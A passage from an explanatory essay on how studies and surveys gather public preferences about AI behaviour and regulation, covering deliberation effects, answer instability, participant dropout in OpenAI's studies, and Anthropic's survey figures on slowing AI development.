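The organisers also choose the information, so they can influence what participants picture as AI. Critics of deliberation have long argued that it favours speakers with status and confidence. People can also change their answers during a discussion without changing their attitudes. In Anthis and colleagues' study, people's own budgets moved by an average of 15.4 points after they had joined a discussion and by 13.9 after an agent had represented them. Some of this movement is probably random, because people rarely divide 100 points the same way twice. How much is unknown, because no group answered twice without a discussion or an agent in between. Some of it may also be object change. For example, someone who had associated AI and privacy with shopping websites might hear about police cameras and move points to limits on government surveillance.

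Surveying the same people again can show whether their preferences last, but it is slow and some participants drop out. About a third of OpenAI's original group did not return for the later study. Those who did ranked new replies, so the study was more a test of the criteria than of whether people's preferences had stayed the same. Even stable answers would not prove that people had the same thing in mind, as the case of Ana and Ben shows.

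The most useful addition for rules about a chatbot's behaviour would be to go back to participants with the proposed rule and some replies that follow from it, and ask whether the rule expresses what they had meant. This takes more of their time and could delay a release, but it checks the step from rankings to rules, where OpenAI had to guess.

### Where general opinion still matters

Studies of how an AI system should behave take its existence for granted, so they can't replace surveys of general opinion about whether to build or restrict AI. A person who thinks companies should stop developing chatbots can't express this by ranking four replies. In Anthropic's survey, 27% of Americans put slowing AI development for safety among their top three ways to make AI serve humanity's interests, while 47% chose legal liability for companies that cause harm.

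Questions about government involvement can reasonably leave "AI" broad, because governments have to make decisions about systems that don't exist yet, and no one can rate those systems' replies. There is also some evidence that support for government involvement doesn't depend much on experience with current products. Among people who used AI every day both at work and at home, 74% wanted the government involved, compared with 71% of all respondents, even though these heavy users presumably had a clearer idea of today's chatbots than most people. They were, however, much less likely to say that development should slow down or stop.

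Respondents could choose only three options and some may have ranked a slowdown fourth, so the 27% figure doesn't measure how many Americans would support one. It also doesn't show what they want to slow. Lawmakers would have to specify whether a law covered the largest language models, humanoid robots or the software that selects videos for children, and people who chose the same option may disagree about which of these to include.
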